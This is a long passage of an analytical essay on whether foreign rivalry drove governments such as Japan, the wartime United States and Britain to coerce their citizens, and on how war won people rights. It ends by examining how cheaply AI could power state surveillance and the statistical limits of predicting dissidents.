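Japan's government did not use its harshest powers on most civilians. *Beyond The Bridge on the River Kwai* (Smith, 2000) found that it conscripted about 1.5 million men for factory work, that these conscripts never made up more than 8% of male civilian employees, and that it never conscripted women for labour. The government relied more on bonuses, patriotic appeals and the threat of conscription than on conscription itself. But it also froze 4.5 million workers in their jobs in 1944, and from April 1944 it sent schoolchildren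 over ten to work on farms and in factories.

Korea had been a Japanese colony since 1910, and Koreans did not have the same protection as Japanese subjects of the empire. Recruiters at first used promises and pressure from local police. By the end of the war, officials were raiding houses at night and throwing men onto trucks. Japan sent more than 300,000 Koreans to its mines, most of them against their will. Nearly 40% of all Koreans sent to Japan ran away from their workplaces. The Foundation for Victims of Forced Mobilization by Imperial Japan reproduces an official Korean count of about 7.8 million mobilisations, mostly inside Korea, but this counts some people more than once. Revisionist writers in Japan still maintain that most of the Korean workers had contracts and good pay.

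The government also silenced critics. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal recorded in *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War* that police arrested people for opposing the war in China, and that universities and schools dismissed teachers who seemed unenthusiastic. The dismissals drew little public protest, which the tribunal took as a sign of how well earlier propaganda had worked.

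Nobody has a reliable total for the deaths. About 1% of miners in Japan died each year by official figures, and Koreans were around 20% more likely to die than Japanese miners. Conditions were far worse in the territories Japan conquered, whose people were not its citizens or colonial subjects. On the Burma–Thailand railway alone, 42,000 to 75,000 Asian workers died, as well as 12,000 to 15,000 prisoners of war.

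Forced labour sustained Japan's coal production during the war, when Koreans dug more than half of the coal. Elsewhere it was often useless. In Java, a Japanese coal mine was meant to yield 300,000 tons a year but never produced more than about 4,000, partly because half of its workers were too malnourished to work. Only a tenth of the wooden boats built there were usable. It seems unlikely that more coercion would have won Japan the war.

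Rivalry did cause Japan's mobilisation, and the threats were real by 1941, but Japan's leaders had done much to create them. According to the tribunal, ministers decided in August 1936 to expand in Asia although they knew this would antagonise the Western powers and make war with the Soviet Union almost inevitable. They then planned to prepare the public for an "extraordinary emergency". An army official later said that only 40% of the budget had gone on the war in China and 60% on expanding the armed forces. The tribunal was run by the victors, and historians have criticised it for treating too much of Japanese policy as a single conspiracy. Many officers sincerely believed that Japan had to build an empire or submit to other empires.

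### The United States, 1917–18

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 after German submarines had sunk American ships. According to vLex's *Espionage Act of 1917*, the attorney general, Thomas Gregory, worried about what he called "warfare by propaganda". Officials did not expect a German invasion, but they feared that pacifists and socialists would persuade young men not to fight.

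President Wilson needed a large army quickly and a public willing to lend money and put up with a war thousands of miles away. The draft supplied about two-thirds of the four million men who served. To win support, Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information, which sent about 75,000 volunteers to give short patriotic speeches in cinemas and other public places. One of its advertisements asked readers to report anyone who spread pessimistic stories. The First Amendment Encyclopedia argues that the administration had to stir up outrage because Germany had not attacked the country directly.

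The American case in 1917 complicates Gibler's theory, in which a threat to home territory leads the public to rally behind its leader. Americans faced no such threat, and their government used propaganda to produce some of the same feeling.

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917 and extended it in 1918 with the Sedition Act, which outlawed "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the government, the flag or the armed forces. Prosecutors brought more than 2,000 cases and won at least 1,055 convictions, according to *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*. They convicted no one of spying or sabotage under the Espionage Act during the First World War. Eugene Debs, who had run for president as a socialist, received a ten-year sentence for a speech that praised three imprisoned opponents of the draft.

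The government also relied on volunteers to spy on their neighbours. The American Protective League had 250,000 members at its peak. In September 1918 they stopped between 300,000 and 500,000 men in New York over three days to look for draft dodgers, according to the historian Lon Strauss in 1914-1918-online's *Social Conflict and Control, Protest and Repression (USA)*. They detained about 60,000 men, but the army kept only 199 as draft dodgers. Newspapers and senators were furious, and the League lost its official support.

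The harm was small compared with the Soviet or Chinese cases. Mobs killed a few people, including a German immigrant, Robert Prager, whom a crowd in Illinois lynched in April 1918. Hundreds of people went to prison for what they had said, and many more learned to keep quiet.

The United States raised its army and helped win the First World War, but it's much less clear that the Espionage Act prosecutions helped. About ten million men registered for the draft on a single day in June 1917, before the act became law, and perhaps three million others never registered despite the penalties.

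War directly caused the draft but only partly explains the prosecutions, which Strauss attributes to long-standing hostility towards radicals and immigrants together with "wartime opportunism". Later arrests support his view. Germany signed the armistice in November 1918 and the army went home, yet the Justice Department arrested about 16,000 suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920, when there was no longer a war for them to obstruct.

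### Britain, 1940–45

Britain faced the most immediate danger of the democracies. German troops reached the Channel in May 1940, France surrendered in June, and an invasion looked possible that summer. The government needed soldiers, aircraft and shells, but had too few workers to provide them all.

On 22 May 1940 Britain's Parliament passed a law in a single day that let the government require people to place "themselves, their services and their property" at its disposal. On paper this was as sweeping as anything in Japan's mobilisation law. Ernest Bevin, the minister who could now tell almost anyone where to work, was a trade union leader who preferred to persuade people where he could. He brought the unions into planning and made employers in essential industries guarantee wages if they wanted to stop workers from leaving. From December 1941 Britain also conscripted unmarried women in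 their twenties, who could choose between the women's services, civil defence and industry. Two years later it began using a ballot to pick about one in ten young conscripts to work in the coal mines.

The government suppressed some dissent too. It banned the communist *Daily Worker* for a year and a half and detained about a thousand people without trial, most of them British fascists. It interned some 27,000 foreigners, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis. More than 800 people died when a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, a ship taking internees and prisoners to Canada. MPs criticised the policy, and the government released most of the internees over the following year or so.

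Strikes were illegal, but the ban was hard to enforce. When miners at Betteshanger in Kent stopped work in January 1942, a court imprisoned three union officials and fined about a thousand men. The other miners stayed on strike. The government needed the coal, so it released the officials after eleven days, and few of the men paid their fines.

Britain mobilised its people so thoroughly that by the middle of 1944 more than half of the labour force was in the armed forces or doing war work. Historians such as Angus Calder have questioned how united the country was, and it lost about 3.7 million working days to strikes that year. But most people accepted the controls because they wanted to win and could see that the rich had ration books too. In July 1945, before the war with Japan ended, they voted the government out.

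Of the five governments, Britain's is the most likely to have coerced its people mainly because of foreign rivalry. Hardly any historians think it would have conscripted women or sent boys chosen by ballot to work in coal mines if there had been no war.

### Was rivalry the cause or a pretext?

The size of the threat did not determine how harshly the five governments behaved. Britain was in much greater danger in June 1940 than the Soviet Union was in 1930 or China was in 1958, yet it was not among the harshest. Both Britain and the Soviet Union restricted people's right to leave their jobs in the early 1940s. The British government had trouble keeping three union officials in prison for two weeks, while Soviet courts convicted about two million people in six months.

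Poverty made the Soviet and Chinese policies far more deadly, so comparing them with Britain's is not entirely fair. Ó Gráda thinks the Great Leap Forward would have done much less damage if China had been twice as rich. But British miners could also strike, newspapers could complain about internment, and voters could remove the government. This fits Hill and Jones's finding, from a much larger dataset, that conditions inside a country predicted repression well.

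| Country | What the government wanted from its people | Part that rivalry played | Would an automated economy need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Grain, factory labour | One cause among several, greatly exaggerated | No |
| China | Grain, labour for steel and dams | One cause of the hurry, and partly a pretext | No |
| Japan | Labour, soldiers, silence | A main cause, but largely self-inflicted | Only the silence |
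| United States | Soldiers, loans, agreement | Caused the draft, partly a pretext for the prosecutions | Perhaps the agreement |
| Britain | Labour, soldiers | The main cause | No |

Rivalry can be both a cause of coercion and a pretext for it. Stalin was afraid of Poland and also found the fear convenient. A leader who is sincerely wrong about a threat may coerce people just as much as one who is right, so anyone testing whether rivalry drives coercion has to look at what leaders believed as well as what their rivals were doing.

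If the people a government coerced had little to do with the foreign threat, domestic motives probably mattered more. The Espionage Act caught no German spies, which suggests that it wasn't aimed mainly at Germany. Turning starving peasants away from railway stations helped the Soviet state keep control of the countryside but did nothing to defend it against Poland. By contrast, Bevin's ballot sent young men to dig coal, which the war effort needed.

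### What the cases can show about AI

These five cases were chosen because coercion occurred, so they cannot show how often rivalry leads to it. Suppose 80 of 100 governments have serious rivals, and 20 of those 80 coerce their people heavily. Of the 20 without rivals, 5 do the same. The rate is 25% in both groups, so rivalry makes no difference. But a historian who studied only the 25 coercive governments would find that 20 had rivals, and might easily conclude that rivalry was to blame.

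A fairer test would include governments that feared falling behind but responded in other ways. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans were convinced that they were losing the race in science. In 1958, the year the Great Leap began in China, Congress responded with a law that paid for student loans and better science teaching. Students had to declare their loyalty to get a loan, but the law did not force anyone to study science. Some governments have also given people more rights during wars to win their support.

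Most of these cases are a poor match for an automated economy, even as examples of what can happen, because the governments mainly wanted labour and food. A government with labour-replacing AI would not need sixteen-year-olds to mine coal, and it would have little reason to take peasants' grain if machines were growing plenty.

The older pattern could still apply while AI has replaced only some workers. A government racing a rival might bar chip engineers and power-line crews from leaving their jobs, much as Britain and Japan did with munitions workers. It would probably need to coerce far fewer people than governments did in the 1940s.

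Propaganda and the suppression of dissent are better precedents for AI, though imperfect ones. Wilson's government wanted recruits and loans, and the Espionage Act was meant above all to protect the draft. A country with an automated army would have no draft to protect. But the government did not imprison Debs to get his labour, and it made the arrests of 1919 and 1920 while it was sending soldiers home. Officials who wanted to continue an expensive or dangerous AI programme might likewise want to silence critics, who can win elections and block new power stations.

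The problem of exaggerated threats also applies to AI. The Soviet political police had strong incentives to find Polish plots, and Litvinov's accurate warnings made little difference. A rival's secret AI system may be even harder to assess than its army, because nobody can measure it from satellite photographs. An intelligence agency or company that wanted more money and fewer restrictions would have good reason to say the other side was ahead.

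## When has rivalry won people more rights instead?

In February 1918, while British conscripts were still fighting Germany, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. The war had made the government depend more heavily on its people. Cases like this support Duvenaud's claim that competition produced liberal democracy. If people generally won their rights because they were needed, AI that replaces their labour could leave them with little to bargain with.

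### How rulers came to bargain

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares the European rulers who built states to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. To pay for their wars, kings taxed the people they controlled and borrowed from merchants. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, and these concessions limited what later rulers could do.

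Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on armed force and keeps the remaining 25. Suppose his subjects now refuse to pay, and putting down their revolt would cost 30. He would lose 5 by fighting them but keep 15 by granting them an assembly that cuts taxes to 65, so he should bargain. But if automated police could put down the revolt for 2, he would keep 23 by fighting.

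Some governments have already avoided the bargain. According to Tilly, a state that neglected war before the twentieth century was likely to disappear. Later, the United States and the Soviet Union armed their allies, whose governments could then survive while concentrating on taxing and controlling people at home. A government that bought automated security forces from abroad would be in much the same position, even if its country had no AI industry.

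Tilly admits that his essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", and later scholars have questioned the history. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argues that representation took hold in England because the crown was strong enough to tax its nobles and make them attend parliament. If she is right, rulers' weakness did less to produce assemblies than Tilly thought. The evidence on conscription and the vote is more recent and easier to test.

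### War and the vote

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) studied countries where not all men could yet vote, from 1817 to about 2000. Without conscription, a country had about a 1.5% chance a year of extending the vote to more men, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Over a four-year war, that works out at about 40% with conscription and 6% without.

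Governments might have extended the vote in return for military service or because they feared that returning soldiers would revolt. Ingesson and colleagues favour the first explanation. Fear of revolt should have led to wider democratic reforms, especially just after wars, but they found no such pattern. Conscription also didn't make governments more likely to give women the vote, which fits the first explanation because almost no country conscripted women. But their data contain only 47 extensions of the vote, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the results.

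The vote also didn't always bring much power. In Germany, one of their examples, Bismarck gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, after the war with France, as he had already done in the North German Confederation in 1867. But the parliament they elected could not dismiss him. Across the whole dataset, conscription made countries no more likely to become democracies and did not protect existing democracies from coups.

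Fear of revolt may still have mattered. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments extended the vote when revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made a revolt at home seem more likely. This is closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to prevent a revolution. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform. Automated armies would weaken both of these pressures for reform.

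Women's suffrage is harder to explain by military need. *War and the political zeitgeist* (Hicks, 2013) found that countries that fought foreign wars in the twentieth century were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. But French women worked in munitions factories throughout the First World War and could not vote until the end of the Second, while women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war. *Women & the Vote* (Teele) finds that where women gained the vote later than men, politicians supported it when they faced real competition and expected women to vote for their party. Politicians would have that incentive even if nobody worked, as long as elections remained competitive.

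Being needed as soldiers often did not win more rights for people who had little other power. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 Britain gave a small minority of Indians a limited vote, but it also extended its wartime powers to imprison people without trial. The United States drafted Black men in both world wars while southern states stopped most of them from voting.

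### The conscription of wealth

Conscription also affected who paid for wars. Before 1914, no country taxed top incomes at more than 10%, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve said in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. By 1920, Britain's top rate was 60%, and the American rate had reached 77%.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage attribute the change to an argument about fairness. Governments were forcing men to risk their lives while factory owners profited from wartime orders, so it seemed right to make the owners pay more. A British MP, George Wardle, told Parliament that a soldier sacrificed far more than someone who gave up a quarter of his income. In America, a newspaper writer complained that the slogan "You conscript men's bodies, why not their money?" appealed greatly to the "unthinking masses".

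Governments also had enormous debts, and the rich had the most money to tax. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by mapping the home addresses of about 840,000 British war dead. The debt was the same for the whole country, but some places lost many more men than others. Between 1918 and 1935, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote for each extra percentage point in the death rate among an area's conscripts. MPs from the worst-hit areas were also more likely to vote for taxing the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too.

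But sacrifice did not always lead to fairer taxes. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* found much smaller increases in countries where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments there wanted investors to rebuild. Tchaouchev cites research showing that areas of Germany that lost more soldiers gave more support to the extreme right.

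### Railways, missiles and the mass army

Governments have wanted armies of millions for only a short part of history. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and argue that railways made such armies possible. Earlier armies had to carry their food or take it from the land they crossed, so a million men would soon have starved. Railways could supply an army that size, and the telegraph let generals command it.

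France first made major use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. In later wars, the great powers' armies were about two million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. That share had averaged only 1.6% in eighteenth-century wars. Railways could supply soldiers but were little help to ships, and between 1813 and 1917 Britain's army grew by more than 1,200% while its navy grew by a little over 150%. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference to the size of armies across the great powers.

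States also shifted to universal conscription as railways spread. Earlier systems often let the rich buy a replacement, so most of the burden fell on the poor. Once governments needed millions of men, they began to conscript the middle classes too, who were better placed to demand something in return.

After 1970, mobilisation fell back to roughly its level before the railways. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to cruise missiles and other precise, long-range weapons, which can destroy a target without bringing an army close to it. This part of their evidence is weaker, because there have been few great-power wars since 1970 and the link with cruise missiles disappears when the two world wars are left out. But mass armies shrank long before AI could have been the cause, and Scheve and Stasavage conclude that governments are unlikely to tax the rich so heavily again.

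### Would the end of the rifleman end democracy?

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026) extends this history to AI. It starts from a familiar account in which armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy and guns later favoured democracy, because knights in castles could no longer put down peasant revolts. The essay suggests that smart, mass-produced weapons may reverse this. A state could arm itself without popular support, and its robots would obey orders that human soldiers might refuse. Empires used to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they policed, so that the police would be more willing to use violence. Autonomous weapons could give rulers the same advantage anywhere.

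One reader objected that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most Europeans could vote. Another thought that democracy depended on soldiers who were skilled as well as numerous, such as the heavy infantry of Athens. A third added the city's trained rowers, who were mostly from the middle and lower classes. These soldiers and rowers could organise, and were too numerous for a ruler to ignore. On this view, it matters a great deal whether the best weapon is a cheap drone flown by a young engineer or an AI model controlled by a few executives.

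One reader argued that winning a battle is much easier than governing an occupied population afterwards, and that robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people to accept a government. The same applies to civil wars and large protests. A government that shoots protesters may end up occupying its own country, and the reader guessed that governments lose such conflicts 5 to 20% of the time. Democracies should be good at avoiding these conflicts because the government's opponents can win power without fighting.

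A defender of the essay replied that a government with enough robots needs to hold only the mines and factories that produce more robots. The reader who had raised the problem of occupation doubted that any number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population, unless the government was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. Another reader pointed out that the two disagreed mainly about whether a government would be willing to do that. The removal of the Cherokee shows that an elected government can be willing to do so, at least to people it does not count as citizens.

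For now, the reader who stressed occupation has the better case. Drones have not replaced infantry even where both sides use them heavily, and in 2024 Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25. But that reader also assumed that a government gains little from a modern economy unless people cooperate, which would no longer hold if AI replaced human labour.

### Schools built to teach obedience

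Agustina Paglayan's *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) gives reasons to doubt that mass schooling was another benefit of rivalry, even though governments needed soldiers and workers who could read. It uses data on 109 countries over two centuries and finds that state-controlled primary schooling appeared, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people already had access to primary schooling when democracy arrived, and democracy made little difference to enrolment.

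Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that rulers built these schools mainly to make children obedient, often after unrest at home. France passed a major school law in 1833, three years after a revolution, and Chile passed one in 1860, the year after a civil war. Both governments were reacting to their own people, and the schools were partly a way to avoid giving them power.

Foreign threats probably played a part too. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that countries invested more in education when they faced military rivals, and Onorato and colleagues found that literacy was associated with greater mobilisation once countries had extensive railways. But generals want recruits who are literate and obedient, so this evidence does not show that rivalry made governments kinder. Drago and Laine expect governments to lose interest in schools when they no longer need workers,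 but if Paglayan is right, some governments would keep them open to teach loyalty.

### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a future he called the "garrison state". Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, and he thought constant fear of war might bring "specialists on violence" to power in place of businessmen and politicians. They would control the economy, make everyone work and use propaganda to keep up morale, while elections became a formality. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to guard against.

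The Cold War was a good test, because the United States faced a nuclear-armed rival for four decades. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg explains why the prediction failed. Many Americans distrusted central power, the Constitution gave opponents many chances to block its growth, and businesses and taxpayers had their own reasons to resist. Congress never put President Truman's plan for universal military training into effect. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies, and military spending fell from about 14% of national output in 1953 to about 9% by 1960. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States win, because tighter state control would have left the economy weaker.

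President Eisenhower also relied on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than a huge army. Replacing soldiers with machines reduced what the government demanded of its citizens. A government that needs its people less may therefore coerce them less in some ways, at least where they can still vote.

The United States still used repression in these years. It investigated the loyalty of millions of federal employees and drafted men to fight in Korea and Vietnam. Rousseau, in *War and Rights*, finds elements of both Lasswell's view and Tilly's over roughly the last century. Wars reduce people's rights at first, but the longer and larger a war becomes, the more those rights tend to expand, because leaders have to win over reluctant populations. A short war fought by machines might restrict rights without later expanding them.

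### Soviet competition and civil rights

Rivalry with the Soviet Union also gave American officials a reason to oppose segregation. The legal historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) how closely diplomats followed foreign reactions to racism in the United States. Soviet newspapers publicised lynchings and segregated schools, and American officials worried about losing support in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against school segregation, partly because discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The Court ruled against it in 1954, and within an hour Voice of America was broadcasting the news abroad.

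The government also tried to improve its reputation by silencing critics. It took away the passports of the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who spoke out overseas against American racism. Dudziak argues that the Cold War favoured reforms that improved the country's image, such as ending legal segregation, over deeper economic change. Activists still had to push the government to act. In 1963, demonstrators marched in Birmingham, Alabama, at great personal risk, and the world saw police dogs attack them.

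This kind of pressure doesn't depend on anyone's labour. A country with an automated economy might still treat its people better to win allies and admirers. But the pressure works only if the rival's criticism is damaging. Soviet propaganda embarrassed the United States because Americans claimed to believe in equality and the world could see that they did not practise it. A government that made no such claim, or whose rivals treated their own people just as badly, would have less reason to reform.

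### Which gains outlasted the need?

Mass armies have been shrinking for half a century, so there is already some evidence of what happens to rights when governments need fewer soldiers.

| Gain | What the government needed | What happened when the need faded |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for men | Conscripts | Survived |
| Very high taxes on the rich | Conscripts and money | Governments largely reversed them |
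| Mass schooling | Obedience, and later skilled workers and soldiers | The need has not faded yet |
| Civil rights laws | A good reputation abroad | Mostly survived, though the courts have weakened some |

In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote. It ended the draft less than two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. The top American income tax rate, by contrast, was above 90% for most of the 1950s and is now 37%. *Taxing the Rich*, a review in EuropeNow, summarises Scheve and Stasavage's argument that progressive taxes became harder to defend as memories of the world wars faded.

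The difference is probably how easily a government can take each gain back. A legislature can cut a tax rate by an ordinary majority, but taking the vote away from eighteen-year-olds would require another constitutional amendment, and politicians who proposed it would have to face those voters first. Most people had also come to think of voting as a right that nobody has to earn by military service.

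The vote has not been fully tested, though, because governments that stopped needing most young men as soldiers still needed them as workers and taxpayers. AI might end all three kinds of dependence at once. People who don't yet have political rights have more to lose, because being needed has been one of the main ways to win those rights. The evidence on oil is consistent with this, since oil money seems to help dictatorships survive but does much less to bring down established democracies.

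## How much does AI strengthen surveillance and force?

A dictator who didn't need people's work would still have reason to fear their protests, and would want to know who was planning them. Learning this used to take a huge staff. In 1989 East Germany had 16 million people, and its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers. The Stasi had filled about 70 miles of shelves with files, and the government still fell that autumn. AI lets a government watch people more closely with far fewer staff, but it helps with some parts of the work much more than others.

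### From collecting data to making arrests

Long before modern AI, governments were collecting more data than they could use. FinCEN, the US agency that tracks financial crime, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Software that could read them all would make old records useful and give governments a reason to collect more.

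AI makes a bigger difference to identification. A city's cameras are of little use to the police if officers have to watch the recordings, but facial recognition can compare every passer-by with a database of photographs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 police contract in north-east China for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Police can also search video for things other than faces. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union gives the example of asking software to find a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. Older programs recognised few kinds of object, often badly, but companies are now building better ones with the techniques behind large language models.

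AI is much less reliable at predicting who will cause trouble than at identifying people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone the police already suspect, but they think picking out future opponents among millions of people with no record is a different kind of problem.

Computers can carry out some punishments automatically, such as blocking a train ticket or freezing a bank account, but arresting someone still takes people. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, who argues that information alone does not prevent protest. To act on it, dictators have relied on local police and "grid workers", who each look after a small area. In the past, a government could hardly tell whether these people were patrolling.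 It can check if they carry phones that report their location, so surveillance also gives rulers more control over their own staff. Robots that never refuse an order could eventually replace many of these staff.

### The price of watching every camera

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that AI could analyse footage from all of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year. His estimate, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, assumed that the software would process one frame from each camera every ten seconds. It also assumed that each frame would take up 1,000 tokens, the small units in which AI models process text and images, at a cost of $0.10 per million tokens.

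A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a camera that supplies one frame every ten seconds would produce 3.15 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens, processing them would cost $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion for 100 million cameras.

Human guards would cost far more than AI. If one guard could watch 20 screens, 100 million cameras would need 5 million guards at any moment, and about 21 million in all to cover nights and weekends. At $40,000 each, the guards would cost $840 billion a year.

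In 2025, Google already charged only $0.10 per million tokens for a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall steeply, so Patel's figure is probably too high for late 2026. The total cost also depends heavily on how closely the government wants to watch people.

| What the software analyses | At $0.10 per million tokens | At $0.01 per million tokens |
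|---|---|---|
| One frame every second | $315 billion | $31.5 billion |
| One frame every 10 seconds | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| One frame every 10 seconds, but only the tenth of frames with movement | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion |

A person can walk about 14 metres in ten seconds, so at one frame every ten seconds, many cameras could miss someone walking past. But this option, the cheapest, might still be good enough to follow someone across a city, since they would pass many cameras.

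The price might not hold at this scale, because Patel's scheme would use about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, around twenty times what Google said it was processing for all its products in October 2025. A government would have to find enough chips and get access to the cameras, many of which belong to shops and homeowners. The estimate also leaves out the cost of connecting the cameras and storing the results. But American state and local governments already spend well over $100 billion a year on police. A rich country could probably afford the scheme, at least with some filtering, so cost is no longer much of a safeguard.

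### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether this technology prevents protest comes from China. Beraja and his co-authors matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The records included 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition firms and the police or other security agencies. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

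Beraja and colleagues found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. When they looked only at unrest they could attribute to the weather, the increase was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI may also have the most protests, even if the AI is effective. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, which police can't influence. Some weather conditions make protest more likely, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in the country. If facial recognition works, those conditions should increase unrest less in places where police already have a lot of the technology.

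They found that one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Weather that would normally have led to 20 extra incidents would instead lead to about 15. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras made no difference on their own, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In its simplest form it is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level once they control for population.

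Although the weather is close to random, AI purchases were not, and the places that bought AI might have changed in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest, police hiring or the ambitions of local leaders could explain the result, and found that none of them did. They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of their recruits worked at desks. They do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

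A newer study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the finding about cameras. It used 8.2 million street photographs to map China's cameras and compared them with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, but the number of cameras alone had no reliable effect. The study's explanation is that facial recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. Cameras did seem to deter protests within about 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a few streets away. These are associations, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways, but two studies with different methods have now found similar results.

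Better information may also change how a dictator treats everyone else. A ruler who doesn't know who the opponents are has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for instance by paying for schools and clinics. Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance lets the ruler arrest the few dangerous people and spend less on the rest. He found that Chinese counties with newer surveillance systems arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Fear of revolt seems to have kept Oman's rulers generous, but it may have less effect on autocrats who can identify their opponents.

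### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the limits of prediction will prevent AI from creating a perfect police state. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and officials have to choose the score at which they will act. If they set the threshold low, the system marks many innocent people as threats, which wastes police time and makes people angry, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

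False positives are a severe problem because serious opponents are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a million are real threats, and that a system correctly classifies 99% of both threats and innocent people. It flags 99 of the 100 threats, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Only about 1 in 100 of the people it flags is a threat.

The arithmetic of detecting rare threats depends on the error rate as well as on how rare the threats are. AI can reduce the error rate, so better AI can help, although Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events."

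| System, for a population of one million | Threats caught | Innocents flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate, 10 threats | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% accurate, 100 threats | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate, 100 threats | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Flags only 0.01% of innocents, 100 threats | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The officials would still face a trade-off between the two kinds of error, but a much easier one. They could also achieve this without a single highly accurate system by adding a second check, as in the third row, as long as it used different evidence and so did not repeat the first check's errors.

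People could do the second check, though Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to create a bottleneck. But if each file took a day, about 45 staff could review all 10,100 people the 99% system flags in a year. A country of 1.4 billion would need roughly 63,000 staff, fewer than the Stasi employed to watch 16 million people. If AI prepared the files, the state would need even fewer.

The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the error rate applies once, every day, or to every face that passes a camera. A system that wrongly flagged a different 0.01% of innocent people every day would flag around 36,000 in a million over a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the total would be lower.

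Their other arguments for the limits of prediction are better. People change their behavior once they know what the police are looking for. Local officials hide unrest or exaggerate threats depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance, so the system is trained on bad data. Some political events are also very hard to foresee. In November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people and set off protests across China. Many of the protesters couldn't have known a week earlier that they would take part.

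### Would a brutal government mind?

False positives restrain a government only if it cares about them. If one in a hundred flagged people is a threat, detaining all of them makes sense to a ruler who thinks missing one opponent is more than about a hundred times as bad as detaining an innocent person. A government that answers to courts and voters is unlikely to take that view, but a dictator who fears a coup might. Stalin's police were not worried about precision in 1937, when they gave each region quotas of people to shoot or send to camps.

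Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people resent mistakes and learn from them that obedience won't keep them safe. The second effect is weak in their own example, where a loyal citizen has a 1% chance of being flagged and an opponent has a 99% chance, so obedience still makes people much safer. It would stop doing so only if errors were far more common, or if the police arrested people to fill a quota.

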